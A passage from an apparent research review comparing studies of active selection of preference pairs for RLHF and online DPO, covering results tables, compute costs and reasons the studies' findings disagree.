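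| GPT-5-mini, harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Skywork, harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Beaver, harmlessness, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa, instructions, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Selection helped most clearly with Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With random pairs, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under the Beaver judge and 12.4 under DeBERTa, while with selected pairs it hardly changed. Results varied so much between runs that a collapse in one of the three could explain the average fall under Beaver.

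In one extreme collapse of this kind, with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero while the win rate rose above 70%. The judge apparently rated an empty response above the starting model's answers.

Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may make fragile training more stable, but the evidence is mixed. Training collapsed less often with selected pairs in two settings with Llama-3.2-3B, but in the last row of the table the average collapsed only with selected pairs. With three runs each, chance could explain much of this.

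A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds without it. The extra three minutes would matter little if people spent a minute on every label, but they are hard to justify when the policy doesn't improve.

Related rules have done better on reasoning problems. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to choose 300 pairs in each of four rounds. GPT-5 labelled the pairs with the correct answers as a reference. A rule that favours varied responses and *low* confidence about which is better beat random choice in five of six tests. Llama3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 24% to 39% with this rule and to 35% with random pairs. Qwen3-4B started at 88% on the same problems and reached about 94% with both methods.

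This suggests that selection helps more when the starting model has a lot to learn. The rule's preference for uncertain pairs over pairs with wide margins may also matter, although the tasks and judges also differed.

### Why the results disagree

The two studies from March and April 2026 differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Information-directed exploration | Active selection in online DPO |
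|---|---|---|
| Pairs it favours | Uncertain preferences | Varied responses, then wide margins |
| Baseline for the main result | Offline training | Random pairs, also online |
| Separate reward model | Yes | No |
| Size of the policy | 9 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Training examples | 200,000 prompts | 10,000 per task |
| Labeller | One simulator | Several reward models and GPT-5 judges |

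The choice of baseline explains much of the apparent conflict. Oh and colleagues used fresh responses on both sides of their comparison, while the tenfold figure includes the benefit of fresh responses in the new method's advantage. The result from Oh and colleagues is not evidence against online training, and it is compatible with most of the saving that Asghari and colleagues found.

The selection rules are also too different for one result to refute the other. A rule that favours wide margins did worse than Fisher information in the tests by Shen and colleagues, so its failure to beat random choice isn't very surprising. A fair test of uncertainty-based selection in online DPO would need a rule that measures uncertainty about the preference.

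But Melikidze and colleagues, also using DPO, trained excellent policies on pairs with wide gaps. Their pairs came from 30 language models of very different quality, and a separate reward model estimated the gaps. Oh and colleagues compared responses from a single policy and relied on that policy's own margins. Wide gaps are probably useful only when the pool contains real differences in quality and the estimates reflect them.

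Keeping a reward model may matter most, because it lets the program use different pairs to learn what people want and to improve the policy. Asghari and colleagues ask the labeller about the most uncertain pair, then train the policy on that pair and on others whose scores are far apart, including responses to prompts nobody has labelled. One informative answer can therefore improve many updates. DPO uses the labelled pair for both purposes, and the pair that gives the most information about people's preferences may be a poor example to train on. The results from ActiveUltraFeedback support this explanation, since the most uncertain pairs were about as good as random ones for training a reward model but worse for training a policy.

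Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, but their best attempt performed much worse than the version with one. They didn't test whether choosing pairs helps less without a reward model, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

Scale could be part of the reason too. If the benefit of choosing pairs grows with the number of labels, an experiment with 10,000 examples may be too small to show it. No experiment has tested choosing pairs with much larger policies, which may need less steering and so benefit less.

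Neither study used human labellers. The tests of BAL-PM and of Zhao and Jun's rule did use recorded human choices. Both found a benefit, but only for the reward model or for picking among existing responses. None of these experiments shows how many human labels query selection would save in training a language model.

### Differences between whole policies

Unlike IDRL, none of these methods chooses comparisons by what they would reveal about the difference in return between two candidate policies. BAL-PM and the Fisher-information rule select for information about the reward, Zhao and Jun try to determine the preference for every pair in the pool, and the two best rules that use labels in ActiveUltraFeedback select for large gaps between single responses.

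The method closest to comparing policies samples two reward functions and shows labellers the response that each one scores highest, since a policy trained on that function might produce it. But it chooses responses one prompt at a time and doesn't calculate what the labeller's answer would reveal about the average difference between the policies over all prompts. In ActiveUltraFeedback, it produced a worse policy and a worse reward model than random choice did.

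Asghari and colleagues have labellers compare responses from the current policy, which keeps the comparisons relevant. But they collect one label for every prompt, even if all 100 heads rank the same response best out of 16 and differ only in how they rank two bad ones. Labelling those two wouldn't change which response is chosen as best for that prompt, though it might help on other prompts.

Training a separate language model for each plausible reward function would take a great deal of compute, but the heads offer an approximation that takes less. Each head defines a candidate policy that picks the response the head scores highest out of the 16. A program could find two such policies whose difference in average reward is uncertain, then ask for the comparison that reveals most about that difference. None of these studies tried this.
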